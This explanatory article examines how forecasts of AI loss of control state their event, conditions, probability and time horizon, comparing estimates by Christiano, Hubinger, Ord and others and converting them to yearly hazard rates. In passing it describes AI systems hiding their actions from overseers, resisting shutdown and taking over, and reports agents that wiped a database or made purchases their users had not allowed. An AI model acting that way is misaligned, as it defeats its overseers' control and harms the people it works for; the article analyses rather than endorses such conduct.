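# Time horizons and plausibility judgements in forecasts of AI loss of control

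## What a forecast of AI loss of control states

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or suffers an equally permanent and severe loss of power over its own future. Many people who study it think artificial intelligence is the largest source, and they often estimate the probability, for example a 10% chance that humanity loses control of AI within ten years. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom). Nothing like this has happened yet, so forecasters can't estimate p(doom) by counting past cases, and they differ in what they mean by it and how they arrive at it.

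In February 2026, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked attendees of the upcoming Summit on Existential Security: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%.

A complete forecast includes an event, a period, the conditions assumed and a probability. Here the event is extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the period runs from February 2026 to the end of 2099, a little under 74 years. The question set no conditions, so respondents had to average over every way the century might go, including those in which governments stop AI development or the technology stalls. The median probability was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The respondents work on these risks, which probably raises the median.

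The question does not mention AI, so the 25% is not an estimate of the chance of losing control of AI. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the further effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

Forecasters leave out a forecast's conditions more easily than its other parts. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), joined the company's board in September 2026. That week he wrote that if we build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it" (reported in Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). His forecast has an event and a condition but no period or probability, and it is compatible with quite a low overall risk. Suppose someone gives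 80% to losing control if a company builds superintelligence with today's methods, and 25% to any company doing so before 2040. That route then contributes 0.80 × 0.25 = 20% to the unconditional forecast. Unless other routes add a lot, a reader who hears only the 80% will overestimate this person's unconditional forecast by a factor of four.

When a forecaster states no condition, readers usually have to guess what the forecast assumes. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed how researchers have put numbers on existential hazards. They read the estimates as "business as usual" forecasts, which assume that people keep working to reduce risk about as hard as they did when the estimate was made. They suspect that this assumption overstates future risk because it ignores what new technology and policy could do.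 But they acknowledge that economic development can make global systems more fragile, which would lead the forecasts to understate risk.

### Probability as a degree of belief

A probability can be a measured frequency. Geologists count how often volcanoes of a certain size have erupted, divide by the years on record and get a chance per year. A probability can also be a degree of belief: how strongly a person expects something, on a scale from 0 to 1, given what that person knows. Someone who holds a degree of belief starts from a prior, the probability before the specific evidence comes in, and revises it by Bayes' theorem:

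P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is the hypothesis and E is the evidence. If the prior is 10% and the evidence is twice as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, the new probability is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.90), or about 18%. Beard and colleagues stress that anyone who gives a subjective probability must still give reasons for it, so that others can challenge or revise it.

A probability of AI loss of control can only be a degree of belief, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. It is also unclear what would count as a trial, such as a year or a new model. This is part of the wider problem of choosing a reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to supply a frequency. A count of zero would tell us little anyway. Beard and colleagues imagine asteroids of a size that has a true strike probability of 0.4% a year, and a 100-year record.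 The chance that the record contains no strikes is 0.996^100, about 67%, so most observers would see no strikes and underestimate the danger. If the event were extinction, nobody could be alive to read a record that contained it.

One respondent can honestly answer the survey's question with 5% and another with 95%, without either having miscalculated. Ordinary forecasts can be checked against outcomes, since about a quarter of the events to which a good forecaster gives 25% should happen. A forecast of a single event with no precedent can't be checked this way. Axios notes that inside an AI company a 10% figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would hear a failure rate for an aircraft. An aircraft's failure rate is based on flights and component tests, but the 10% for AI has no such record behind it. That doesn't make the belief arbitrary, but it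 can be judged only by the reasons for it.

### What counts as loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it in nearly the same words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a slightly different definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". If governments ended an episode by switching off most of the world's data centres for a year, they would have had a clear but ruinously expensive way to regain control. That episode would count as loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition, but arguably not under the Singapore Consensus's.

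Loss of control also has an active and a passive form. In the active form, AI systems themselves undermine human control, for example by hiding what they do from their overseers or resisting shutdown. In the passive form, people and institutions come to rely on AI for more and more decisions until they can no longer oversee or reverse those decisions. The Singapore definition covers both forms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* confines its loss-of-control section to the active form and covers similar passive scenarios partly under risks to human autonomy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) has a narrower scope. It considers only active loss of control that no human intended, caused by systems that seek power, and assesses it from the developer's perspective.

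These choices can change a forecast greatly. A person who thinks that a gradual handover is the main danger could report a high probability under the Singapore definition and a low one under the definition that Uuk and colleagues use. The passive form is also hard to forecast with a deadline, because a slow handover has no obvious date.

Some definitions are so broad that the event has arguably happened already. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, note that a literal reading could include a coding system that wiped a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing, or an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had asked only for the cheapest option.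 They doubt that the drafters intended this reading, which would make the probability of loss of control 100%.

Their own proposal is to speak of degrees. They place each scenario by its severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and they distinguish:

- **Deviation**: some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control**: great damage, difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but possible.
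- **Strict loss of control**: maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction.

To draw the boundaries, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They used that cost as a proxy for both severity and persistence, on a logarithmic scale where 100 corresponds to $550 trillion. They adapted the threshold between deviation and bounded loss of control, about $1.4 billion or 62 on the scale, from a US government risk assessment. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, four were strict, and none was a deviation. From this they conclude that researchers who write about loss of control generally mean something far worse than a wiped database.

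The scheme is useful for asking forecasters which degree of loss of control they mean, but the measurements behind it are limited. Because the same dollar figure supplies both coordinates, the plot cannot show a scenario that is severe but brief, or mild but permanent. Stix and colleagues also exclude human disempowerment as too uncertain, a large omission for forecasting because disempowerment is half of what the February survey covered. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that extinction need not follow even where regaining control is impossible, because people might live on indefinitely in a dystopia or at the margins of a world that AI systems run.

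### How the endpoint changes the number

Public forecasts seldom give a probability for loss of control itself. They usually give one for an outcome that loss of control might lead to, and the outcomes vary. In September 2026, Axios listed several figures: Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% for human extinction from AI, Elon Musk's "as high as 20%", and a 25% chance from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that things go "really, really badly". Only one figure in the list had a time limit, the estimate by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger of over 10% for extinction within a decade. Amodei's wording covers outcomes in which nobody dies and no AI system escapes control, so his higher figure does not show that he is more worried about extinction than Hinton.

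The effect is easiest to see when one person answers several questions at once. In 2023 Christiano published a set of estimates, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* lays out:

- AI takeover: 22%. Of this, 15 points are for systems that humans build, and 7 for smarter systems that those systems build later.
- Most humans die within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete: 20%. Of this, 11 points come from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war.
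- Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building such AI: 46%. This adds to the 22 points for takeover the 9 for deaths from other causes, and another 15 for failures such as a permanent dystopia.

A journalist could fairly quote 20%, 22% or 46% from Christiano's estimates, though all three figures reflect the same view of the world. By these numbers, takeover kills most people about half the time (11 of 22 percentage points), and almost half the risk of mass death (9 of 20 points) involves no takeover.

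Other causes matter just as much for the remaining endpoints. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic effects. It also separates catastrophic risks, which affect roughly 10% of the world's people but allow recovery, from existential risks, which do not allow recovery. Forecasters often set the catastrophic threshold at the death of 10% of humanity, which is much stricter than harm to 10%. A terrorist group could cause that many deaths with a pathogen designed with the help of an AI system that did exactly as its users asked. A dictatorship with obedient AI could permanently disempower nearly everyone else, also without anyone losing control of an AI system.

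For any endpoint, then, the total splits in two. Taking extinction as the example:

P(extinction) = P(loss of control) × P(extinction | loss of control) + P(no loss of control) × P(extinction | no loss of control)

Only the first product belongs to a forecast of loss of control. The probabilities of some endpoints also constrain each other. Extinction entails the death of at least 10% of humanity, so a forecaster cannot coherently give extinction a higher probability than the death of at least 10% over the same period. No such limit applies between takeover and mass death, because either can happen without the other.

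In the discussion under the February survey, Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, put AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that, given a takeover, literal human extinction within the following 300 years is around 25% likely. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of a takeover in the next ten years followed by extinction within 300 years of the takeover. This could easily be misreported as a 9% chance of extinction in the next ten years.

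Even the same wording can refer to different events. One respondent to the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if no humans of the present-day kind remained. "Existential catastrophe" is also ambiguous. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds that it is not completely clear which events qualify and that usage varies, and Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, observe that such terms can be normative as well as descriptive. Two forecasters who expect the same future may therefore report different probabilities because they disagree about whether that future would be a loss.

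### Where the number comes from

Beard and colleagues examined ten methods for producing a probability and rated each on its rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication. The ratings are themselves informal expert judgements.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
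| Extrapolation from past data, toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large existing models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighting experts by past accuracy or similar | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
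| Structured expert discussion | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Extrapolation uses base rates, which measure how often an event occurred among past cases. It works tolerably for asteroids, but for AI a forecaster has to take the cases from somewhere else. Decomposition breaks an unprecedented event into steps and multiplies the chance of each, given the ones before. Fault trees do this with a diagram of how a system could fail, and Bayesian networks extend the idea to steps that depend on one another. Readers can follow the arithmetic but may not be able to see how the inputs were chosen. Beard and colleagues cite two analyses of the risk that laboratory work on influenza starts a pandemic, which used the same simple model but produced estimates that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

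Large scientific models, such as climate models, score best in the table. Researchers had adapted them to pandemics, climate change and asteroids, but not to AI. A forecaster can also use scenarios, which means imagining as many routes to extinction as possible, judging how typical each is of the ways the future could go, and then estimating what share of all futures ends badly. The estimate is still one person's judgement, but readers can see the reasoning behind it.

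As of 2020, every source on AI in the review relied at least partly on subjective opinion, compared with 45% of all its sources. Beard and colleagues find this unsurprising, given the lack of alternatives, but they say forecasters seldom used opinion well, because few had trained themselves to judge their own uncertainty or said how uncertain they were. They single out AI as a field that relied on unstructured surveys and would gain from more structured ways of combining expert opinion.

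Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) replied to the review the same year. In GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Baum summarises the reply and notes that, in the review's ratings, the methods that give better results are harder to use. The pattern is loose (weighting experts scores poorly on nearly everything), and Beard and colleagues answered that forecasters could easily improve both the quality of results and ease of use. Baum also treats severity as part of the probability. An existential catastrophe is an event that passes some minimum severity, so its probability depends on how likely the initial event is and how likely that event is to pass the minimum. Beard and colleagues had set the minimum at the collapse of civilisation, whereas other studies set it at extinction.

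Finally, Baum questions whether decision-makers need a precise probability. An action that lowers a risk and has no downside is worth taking whether the risk is 1% or 30%, and decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the probability it produces. On this view, a precise probability adds little to the case for an AI safeguard with few downsides, but it matters much more for a measure with major downsides, such as halting AI development.

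## Choosing the period a forecast covers

The probability of losing control of AI also depends on the forecast's time horizon, which is the period from the day of the forecast to its end date. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures are consistent because the three years include the first one, so the probability cannot fall as the end date moves further away. Time horizons for AI forecasts range from a few months to a century, and some well-known forecasts have no end date.

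### A century or a fixed year

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and about 1 in 6 from all causes. Ord argues that humanity entered an unusually dangerous period with the first atomic bomb in 1945. He expects people either to bring the risks under control or to fall victim to one of them within a few centuries, so a hundred-year forecast covers a good part of the period.

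A century also suited what people expected in 2020 about when advanced AI would arrive. Ord started from roughly a 1 in 2 chance that AI able to outperform people at almost every task would arrive within the century, so his 1 in 10 estimate of catastrophe implies about a 1 in 5 chance if such AI arrives. A ten-year forecast would have left out most of the risk that concerned him.

The longer the period, the more a forecast depends on how people respond to the danger. Ord assumed that humanity would take the risks more seriously as they grew, and wrote that he would otherwise have put the total risk at about 1 in 3. The same assumption matters much less over Christiano's shortest period, because governments would have only twelve months to react, compared with a hundred years in Ord's.

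Other forecasters name a year. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimate for power-seeking AI ends in 2070, and the February survey's question covered the time before 2100. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a probability of roughly 35% to 40% for some form of AI takeover by 2040. A named year gives everyone the same deadline, but the period shrinks as time passes. "Before 2100" covered 74 years in 2026 and will cover 64 in 2036, so someone who still answers 25% after ten uneventful years has become more pessimistic about the years that remain.

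A distant end date also hides disagreement about timing. Suppose two people both give a 25% chance of a catastrophe before 2100, but one gives a 20% chance of one before 2036 and the other gives only 2%. They would give the same answer to a survey about 2100, but would probably disagree about much of what a government should do next year.

### The next decade

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he thought the chance was ">10% within the next decade". CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, reported that the post followed the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on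 track to do so.

Hubinger later said that the risk from current models was low. His forecast is therefore about systems that do not exist yet, so its period has to be long enough for companies to build them. The Financial Express article *'AI could kill all humans'* links the focus on the next decade to the possibility that AI systems will speed up the development of their successors.

"The next decade" is easy to misquote as "this decade". The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, reports Hubinger's wording correctly in the body of the article but makes this mistake in the summary at the top. Hubinger's period ends in September 2036, whereas this decade ends in 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts, so the summary attaches the same probability to less than half the time. The mistake may come from a post by Coxon, quoted in the same article, that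 refers to "the end of the decade".

### One to three years

In his statement, Christiano explains why his forecast covers such a short period. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. The AI systems doing this research would then build better AI researchers. Within six months of full automation, he argues, the field could make more algorithmic progress than in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes this would result in superintelligence. Meanwhile, companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence.

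Eighteen months plus six months is two years, which a three-year forecast covers but a one-year forecast does not. That fits the numbers in the footnote, where the risk is 4 percentage points in the first year and 11 in the following two years together. Christiano says the numbers are his subjective beliefs and do not come from a model.

He returned to the subject in November, first in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which appear in transcript in Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, and then on a podcast with Dwarkesh Patel. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes the podcast at length. The statements differ in their events and conditions as well as their periods:

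| Occasion | Event | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September statement | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year | None | 4% |
| September statement | Same | Three years | None | 15% |
| November lecture | AI takeover | Three years | None | "High risk" |
| November lecture | AI takeover | Not stated | Fastest and easiest development | About 50% |
| November podcast | Loss of control | One year | None | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
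| November podcast | Loss of control | One year | Developers go full speed ahead | Significantly more than 10% |
| November podcast | Superintelligence exists | One year | No slowdown | About one in three |

*Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (EconoTimes, 2026) presents the 50% as a three-year figure that holds if AI companies take no proactive steps. In the lecture, Christiano compared the risk to a coin flip if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he gave no period in that sentence. He had mentioned three years a minute earlier, so EconoTimes's reading is natural, but it is an inference. Christiano also said he hoped the probability was much lower, because he did not expect development to go that fast. Comparing this 50% with September's 15% would therefore greatly exaggerate how much his view had changed.

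The one-year figure is closer to a like-for-like comparison, but its wording, "more like 10% than 1%", is loose. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) rounds it to 10%. But someone who thinks in multiples could use the same words for 4%, since 4 is four times 1 and 10 is only two and a half times 4.

Christiano became more worried in those two months. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he raised his probability of sustained acceleration in AI from 50% to about two thirds, based on data he had low confidence in. If all the risk depended on that acceleration and nothing else changed, a 4% risk would rise to 4% × (0.67 / 0.50), or a little over 5%. A true 10% would need another reason, such as greater pessimism about what happens once AI accelerates.

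Christiano uses even shorter periods, without giving probabilities for them. In the lecture he saw meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months, but added that much of the risk lay further out. A month earlier, BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* quoted him on a six-to-18-month horizon for a different event, the existence of AI systems that humanity would struggle to defeat if they wanted to escape its control. Such systems could exist for years without trying to escape.

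### The windows of official risk assessments

The UK government sets the period for assessing a risk by the type of risk. Its National Risk Register covers acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. Officials assess accidents and natural hazards over five years. They assess malicious risks, such as cyber attacks, over two years because malicious threats can change much more quickly, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The government's *Risk assessment methodology* defines likelihood as the chance that a reasonable worst-case scenario happens at least once in the period.

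According to the UK government's *About the National Risk Register*, officials lengthened the register's window from two years to five in the 2023 edition because they could assess non-malicious risks with confidence further ahead. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, welcomed the change.

By this rule, a forecast should cover as long a period as the assessors can foresee. Loss of control of AI does not fit well into either the two-year or the five-year window. It can happen without any human intending it, which suggests the five-year window, but an AI system that works against its overseers may change its methods as fast as any human attacker, so there is also a case for the shorter one. The register does not settle which window applies, because it treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually erodes security or the way of life. The UK government's *Chronic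 Risks Analysis* considers traditional probabilistic assessment less effective for such risks and uses scenarios. It suggests that organisations develop each scenario from one year ahead to 20 years and beyond.

A slow handover of decisions to AI would be chronic in this sense, but a sudden takeover would clearly be acute. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for the Cabinet Office that the science department's separate AI risk register already included them. If officials accepted Christiano's 15% over three years, their five-year figure would have to be at least as high, which would put loss of control in the 5% to 25% likelihood band or above it. The national register's pandemic scenario is in that band and has the highest impact score.

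The official period in the United States is much longer, because a 2022 law requires the government to assess global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. RAND (2024) did research for that assessment. It also considered whether each risk would rise or fall in the coming decade, which is easier to judge because it doesn't require a probability of the catastrophe itself. It still found the uncertainties about AI especially large.

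### Starting the clock at an event

A forecast period can also begin with an event, as in Christiano's 2023 estimates for the ten years after people build AI that makes human labour obsolete. This separates disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive from disagreement about how dangerous it will be, which forecasts tied to a calendar date combine.

Suppose two people agree that there is a 20% chance of losing control within ten years of AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. One puts the chance of AGI arriving before 2035 at 60%, and the other puts it at 10%. The possibility of AGI before 2035 then contributes 12 percentage points to the first person's forecast of loss of control before 2045, and only 2 to the second person's. An event-based period, such as the ten years after AGI, would show that the two agree about the danger.

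Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, doubts that AGI will arrive soon. He argues that AI's impressive results in mathematics do not show that it can invent new theories or keep improving itself without people. He also calls predictions that AGI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. If correct, his argument is a reason to give loss of control a low probability over short periods. It is much less relevant to what would happen in the ten years after AGI, because it mostly concerns whether and when people could build AGI.

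The starting event is difficult to recognise. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%*, a critic objects that a popular forecasting question defines AGI by a few indicators, including a video game and a school exam, and that a company could train one system on those tasks without making it general or dangerous. The critic would rather forecast automated AI research directly. The original poster replies that AI as good at this research as the best company staff would be the most relevant test, but that people might pass the point of no return before they could confirm the result.

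### Forecasts with no date

Some forecasts don't specify a period. In the TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), who was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives about a 50% chance that "we all die because of the development of smarter-than-human AI systems". He writes that actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, but the deaths could come after that period.

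Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, drawing on the British newspaper Express, quotes Irving's explanation of the 50%. After years of thought he had concluded only that the risk was between 10% and 90%, so he decided it was most honest to give the middle. He does not expect his number to leave that range before humanity either survives or fails to. Ten quiet years would not by themselves require him to lower the 50%. If his bolder claim about decisions is right, the outcome will be settled by October 2036, even if nobody can see by then which outcome it is.

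In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend making predictions without dates. They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die, but they do not claim to know when. They argue that some features of the future are easy to predict even when others are nearly impossible to predict. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without knowing where each molecule will end up.

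An outcome can be predictable even when its timing is not. A life insurer knows that every customer will die but not in which year. But the insurer has death records, and physicists have a theory of heat and many observations of melting ice cubes. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so the prediction about AI depends entirely on two claims, neither of which the ice cube example supports. The first is that current training gives AI systems goals their makers did not intend, and the second is that a superintelligence with such goals would defeat any human resistance.

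The comparison also assumes that the outcome does not depend on the date. Ice melts the same way in any year, whereas superintelligence might be less dangerous in 2045 than in 2030 if alignment research succeeds in between. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this by limiting their claim to something like current techniques. This makes the claim easier to defend, but anyone estimating the total risk then has to consider when superintelligence will arrive. Suppose the chance of extinction is 95% with today's methods and 30% with methods that will be ready by 2040. If superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2045, the total risk is 62.5%. If it is certain to arrive in 2030, the total risk is 95%.

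An undated prediction better supports the policy the two want, an international halt to the development of superintelligence. If the outcome is nearly certain no matter when someone builds superintelligence, governments need to stop anyone from building it, and uncertainty about the date is a reason to start early. But a government that has to weigh AI against other dangers, or decide how much to spend this year, needs some idea of the timing.

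### What speaks for long and short periods

A long period covers more of the risk. Someone who hears only Christiano's 4% might conclude that AI is a modest problem, although he expects most of the danger to come after the first year. Surveys have asked researchers about extinction both with a 100-year limit and without one, partly because a limit leaves out any extinction after that. A forecast for a short period is more useful for the decisions people face now. A company deciding whether to train a new model this winter learns little from a probability for 2100.

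Short forecasts can also be checked sooner, but if the probabilities are low and the event doesn't happen, the result is only weak evidence for one forecast over another. An observer might give equal weight to Christiano's 4% and a sceptic's 0.1%. If a year passes without loss of control, Bayes' theorem lowers the weight on Christiano's figure from 50% to 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.999), or 49%. After three years, comparing his 15% with 0.3%, the weight would be 46%. Someone testing Ord's 10% against 0.1% would have to wait until 2120 for the weight on Ord's figure to fall to 47%.

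*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, found no tendency for people to predict that human-level AI will arrive just before the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala used 95 dated predictions and compared the dates with the predictors' life expectancies. They were testing one version of critics' long-standing suspicion that AI forecasters pick dates just far enough away to avoid embarrassment. In this version, forecasters pick dates soon enough to benefit from AI but too late to face their critics.

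In the other version, AI is always about 20 years away. The predictions fit this version better, with more than a third putting AI 16 to 25 years ahead. That distance is convenient for a forecaster because it is close enough to attract interest and far enough away for most people to forget the prediction. But the clustering alone doesn't prove a motive, and most of the predictions fell outside that range. The paper also reported that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

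Their data concern the arrival of AI, and nobody has run the same test on forecasts of loss of control, which are too recent. The charge of avoiding refutation fits poorly with one-year and three-year forecasts, because the forecasters will still be in their jobs when the date comes. Short periods instead raise the suspicion that they were chosen to create urgency. Infobae relays a point from the technology site Gizmodo that some AI safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them, although Gizmodo thought it cynical to leave the matter there. A forecaster can also avoid refutation over a short period by keeping the probability low, or by repeating "within the next decade" every year so that the newest deadline is always ten years off, even though only the first deadline tests the original forecast.

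Forecasters can also fix the probability and report the date by which it is reached. The opening post in the forum discussion proposes that people who work on AI risk should treat the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving as the deadline for preventing catastrophe. People usually quote the median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, but the post argues that planning for the median is reckless when extinction is at stake. It cites a 10% chance of AGI in 2026, taken from a combination of forecasting sites. One commenter puts the chance below 1 in 10,000 even by the end of 2035.

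The same idea works for loss of control. On Ord's figures, the risk from AI reaches 10% in 2120. Hubinger's figure for extinction passes 10% before September 2036, and a straight line between Christiano's two September figures reaches it in late 2028. Most people find the difference between 2028 and 2120 easier to grasp than the difference between percentages over unequal periods. But the early part of a forecast is often the least reliable. Two people with a median of 2036 for AGI can easily disagree by several years about the 10% date, because it depends on how much probability they give to unlikely, very fast routes.

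### Why the periods became shorter

Between 2020 and 2026, published forecasts came to cover shorter periods, mainly because people expected powerful AI sooner. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra put the median arrival date of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, at around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040. By 2026, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with her, she expected AI that beats the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. These milestones differ somewhat, but the expected dates moved earlier. 80,000 Hours describes the widely read scenario *AI 2027* (2025) as a route to AGI by 2027 and AI takeover by 2030.

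*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Semafor, 2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. On the podcast, he said his most obvious mistake was expecting much slower progress than had occurred. He cited AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science, and data from Anthropic and the evaluation group METR consistent with the pace of progress having roughly doubled over six to 12 months.

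As the expected arrival of superintelligence moves closer, extending a forecast over a long period adds little. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2032 probably places most of the risk before 2040, so their probabilities for "by 2040" and "by 2100" are similar, and the nearer date is more useful to a government. Surveys have also moved towards nearer dates. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) charts a study in which experts estimated the likelihood of catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030.

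People still use long periods to cover the whole risk, as in the February survey, or to comply with a law, as in the American 30-year assessment. Long periods also suit some sceptics. In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the podcaster Prakash Narayanan expects AI to begin improving itself within a year but still gives "literally zero" for doom by 2050, because he thinks market competition will keep any one AI from taking over. Many people who worry about AI would give a similar probability for the next year, but his claim is much stronger because it covers 24 years, most of them after he expects AI to have begun improving itself.

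## Comparing forecasts that cover different periods

Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at over 10%. According to Klainerman, Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The figures rest on different assumptions and cover different periods. A reader can adjust for the different periods by converting each figure to a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet.

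### From yearly rates to a total

A 1% chance of catastrophe every year does not add up to 100% over a century. Adding the years counts the risk in years that come after the catastrophe has already happened. The right method is to work out the chance of getting through every year safely and subtract it from 1:

1. If the chance of the event in the first year is p₁, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − p₁.
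2. The second year's chance, p₂, already assumes a safe first year. The chance of getting through both is therefore (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂). With 1% every year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99^100, or 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of catastrophe.
3. The danger is present all year, so split a year with hazard rate h into n equal parts, each with a chance of h/n. The chance of getting through the year is (1 − h/n)^n, which approaches e^(−h) as the parts get smaller.
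4. Multiplying these terms for successive years adds their exponents, which gives the total probability:

P = 1 − exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N))

To go the other way, from a total probability P over T years to an average rate, the formula is −ln(1 − P) / T. For 10% in ten years, −ln(0.9) is 0.1054, so the average rate is about 1.05% a year. Simply dividing 10% by ten gives 1%, which is close enough for most purposes. The shortcut fails for large probabilities. Williams's 70% over three years is a rate of 40% a year, whereas simple division gives 23%. (A rate of 40% means a 33% chance in any single year, because 1 − e^(−0.40) = 0.33. For small risks the two are nearly equal.)

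| Forecast | Event | Period | Probability | Average rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | 10% | 0.11% |
| February 2026 survey, median | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | About 74 years | 25% | 0.39% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction from AI | 10 years | Over 10% | Over 1.05% |
| Williams, 2026 | Extinction from AI, without regulation or a slowdown | 3 years | 70% | 40% |

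The conversion puts forecasts for different periods on one scale, but it does not account for differences in the events and conditions they cover. An average can also hide large changes in the rate over time. Ord's rate is a tenth of Hubinger's, yet someone could accept both forecasts if they thought nearly all of the century's risk fell in the next decade.

According to the formula, someone who accepts both Hubinger's 10% by September 2036 and the survey's median of 25% before 2100 must expect the rate to fall from 1.05% a year to an average of about 0.29% a year after 2036. If it stayed at 1.05% to the end of 2099, the total would be about 54%. Christiano's one- and three-year figures imply that the rate rises in the near term, from about 4% in the first year to about 6% in each of the next two.

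### One panel's answers for three dates

Changes in a rate are easier to see when the same people answer for several dates. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results.

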